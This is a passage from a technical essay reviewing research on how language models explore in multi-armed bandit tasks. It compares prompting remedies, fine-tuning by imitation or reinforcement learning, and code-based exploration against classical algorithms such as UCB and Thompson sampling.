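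The study split each player's shortfall into the loss from pressing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from uninformative buttons by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing buttons.

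This task shows that language models can be poor at gathering information even when they have no reward to pursue instead, which makes the failure different from Gemma's greedy one. Presses earned no reward, and the best strategy was to keep pressing the button most likely to be the odd one out. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. With reasoning, the button it was pressing by the end of the longest games had, on average, a 61% probability of being the odd one out.

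*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on complete bandit games. None of these is a flagship model. The three arms gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the researchers changed only the arms' names. The table shows regret, scaled so that always playing the best arm scores 0 and always playing the worst scores 1. Each range covers three scenarios (a plain bandit, a farm and a clothing shop), with ten runs in each.

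| Player | Random codes as names | "Highest" on the best arm | "Highest" on the worst arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random codes, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. This is weaker evidence of exploration than it seems, because without noise a player only has to try each arm once to find the best one. The last column is more informative. In one scenario, OLMo played the worst arm in nearly every round because that arm was called "Highest".

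A Bayesian player would also use the names as part of its prior, and would do well when they are accurate. When they are misleading, a player who stays with the arm called "Highest" is stuck like the greedy player in the two-armed example. A Thompson sampler that gave the name a 90% chance of being accurate would soon try another arm. The experiment can't show whether OLMo plays greedily or has a prior even stronger than that. Gemini mostly avoided getting stuck, but its regret was 0.56 in the clothing scenario when interpreting the misleading names required knowledge about clothes and climate.

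The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though subtracting 100 from every reward makes no difference to a UCB rule. Austin and colleagues conclude that the models evaluate a reward relative to a scale of expected rewards learned from their training text, which is rare evidence about the unknown prior.

### Summarising the history

The simplest remedy is to replace the list of rounds with each arm's count and average. This guarantees sufficient-statistic invariance when rewards are 0 or 1, but it doesn't correct the prior or make the model explore.

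The summary's measured effect is uncertain. In the 200-round test of GPT-4, the share of runs that lost the best arm was 12% without the summary and 3% with it. Each condition had 40 runs, so the difference is about five runs against one and could be luck. In shorter tests without the hint or written reasoning, the share was 50% without the summary and 60% with it, over ten runs each.

Good summaries are harder to find when rewards depend on a context. Harris and Slivkins tried showing GPT-4o only the past rounds whose contexts were most similar to the current one, or averages over groups of similar contexts. On a task with five arms and five-dimensional contexts, the best combination found the right arm about 60% of the time, well below linear regression.

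*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) goes further and includes each arm's estimated reward and UCB exploration bonus in the prompt. The model then only has to add two numbers per arm and pick the arm with the largest sum. If it does, UCB's regret guarantee applies in full, but the exploration comes from the surrounding program, which computes the bonuses.

### Training on bandits

The theory applies again when a language model is fine-tuned on a UCB player's histories. This is Algorithm Distillation, which ideally produces a copy of the teacher. Nie and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to UCB on film recommendation, where rewards depend on the user.

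In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), Sanxing Chen, Xiaoyin Chen and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. For imitation, they trained the model on 32,000 UCB decisions, each with the calculation written out. For reinforcement learning, they trained versions on three kinds of reward: the bandit's own, a less noisy one based on regret, and one that gave 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as UCB. Training runs had 50 rounds and test runs had 300. The table shows results for five-armed Gaussian bandits, with 64 runs per player.

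| Player | Average reward | Plays of the best arm | Runs that never play it after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Imitating UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded by the bandit | 1.01 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Rewarded by regret | 1.01 | 81% | 3.1% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 7.8% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0% |
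| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

Every kind of training closed most of the gap in reward. Qwen's original fault was the opposite of Gemma's, since it never abandoned the best arm but spread its choices too widely. Training made it greedier, and the versions trained on UCB's choices lost the best arm slightly more often than UCB itself. These are differences of two or three runs out of 64, but the model's written reasoning suggests a cause. The version rewarded for matching UCB settled on its own formula,

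$$\bar\mu(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}},$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of plays of arm $a$. UCB has $\log t$ in the numerator, so the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing. With $C=0.5$ and four plays, UCB's bonus rises from 0.49 in round 50 to 0.60 in round 300, while the model's stays at 0.32. An arm that starts badly can therefore drop out for good. The reward does little to correct this, because late in a run UCB itself nearly always plays the arm with the best average.

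The imitator was more faithful but more brittle. After training on rewards of 0 and 1, it miscalculated when rewards were negative, which a perfect copy of UCB would not have done, and its worst runs were much worse than UCB's.

The theoretical target for the versions trained on the bandit's reward is the Bayes-optimal policy for those tasks and that horizon. A smaller Qwen, with 3 billion parameters, failed to improve when trained on the regret-based reward but learned from a UCB teacher, which fits the earlier point that labels are easier to learn from. Sanxing Chen and colleagues say that their regret-based reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is true within one task but not across tasks, because the reward divides each task's regret by the gap between its best and worst arms. In the two-armed example, if B always succeeded when it was good, its expected reward would be 0.52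 and it would be the better choice for a single round. The rescaled reward would still favour A, because A is the better arm in 60% of tasks.

Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning. The models explored more than before, though still not enough.

*Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a newer method that needs no classical teacher and instead repeatedly trains a model on its own low-regret runs. The theory suggests a risk, because a trainer must know which arm is best to pick out low-regret runs. Suppose that in the two-armed example the trainer keeps only runs with no regret. The kept runs play B throughout when B is good and A throughout when it isn't. An ideal student starts with B 40% of the time and never switches, which loses 0.144 per round, more than greedy play does. Milder selection would do less harm. A trainer can check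 for this problem by testing whether the model still abandons an arm after several failures.

### Leaving exploration to a program

Ordinary code can also do the exploring for a language model. Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick a few promising films for a user from a set of 1,682, then ran UCB1 on those films for 1,000 rounds. With ten films, the total reward was 735 for Mistral-7B's suggestions and 672 for Qwen 2.5's, compared with 570 for a random choice. UCB1's regret guarantee holds however the language model was trained, but only relative to the best film on the list, so UCB1 can't find a film the user would love if the model left it out.

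Giving a model a Python interpreter had mixed results. On a small linear task, it made GPT-4 better than GPT-5.2 at choosing the best arm, but the test took over six hours and cost about \$70, instead of five minutes and a few dollars. On the text-based task, GPT-4o with the interpreter did worse than every other version. If a model writes a correct UCB1 program and uses it to choose every arm, the classical guarantee applies. But the model can still fail to identify the problem as a bandit or choose the wrong method before writing the program.

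### Two ways a language model could explore anyway

Broad training might supply exploration without any of these remedies. Text contains many records of trial and error, such as debugging threads, laboratory notes and game records, and a model that imitates good experimenters would experiment too. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) partly supports this idea. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to classify text from rewards in the prompt. But they learned well only when the researchers added randomness and left out the unsuccessful attempts, so the models did not supply all of the exploration themselves.

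A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes records of trial and error, then compare them on noisy bandits with meaningless names before any tuning. Testing them again after tuning would show whether tuning makes them greedier.

The other possibility is that a reasoning model learned UCB from textbooks and calculates it in every round. GPT-4's success at temperature zero and the formulas in Qwen's reasoning are both consistent with this. But written reasoning alone is not enough evidence. In the tests of Schmied and colleagues, Gemma's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, yet it still took the greedy action in 64% of those cases. A tester should therefore check that the model's choice follows from its calculation, and then change an arm's count in the prompt while keeping its average the same. If the model uses UCB, its choice should change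 exactly when the arm with the highest UCB changes.

A model that passed the test over long runs would have UCB's guarantee for each task, apart from its errors, whatever its training text or prior. The kind of error would still matter. A model that picks a random arm in 2% of rounds loses little and keeps learning about every arm, but one that always omits the $\log t$ from UCB's exploration bonus can permanently stop choosing the best arm.
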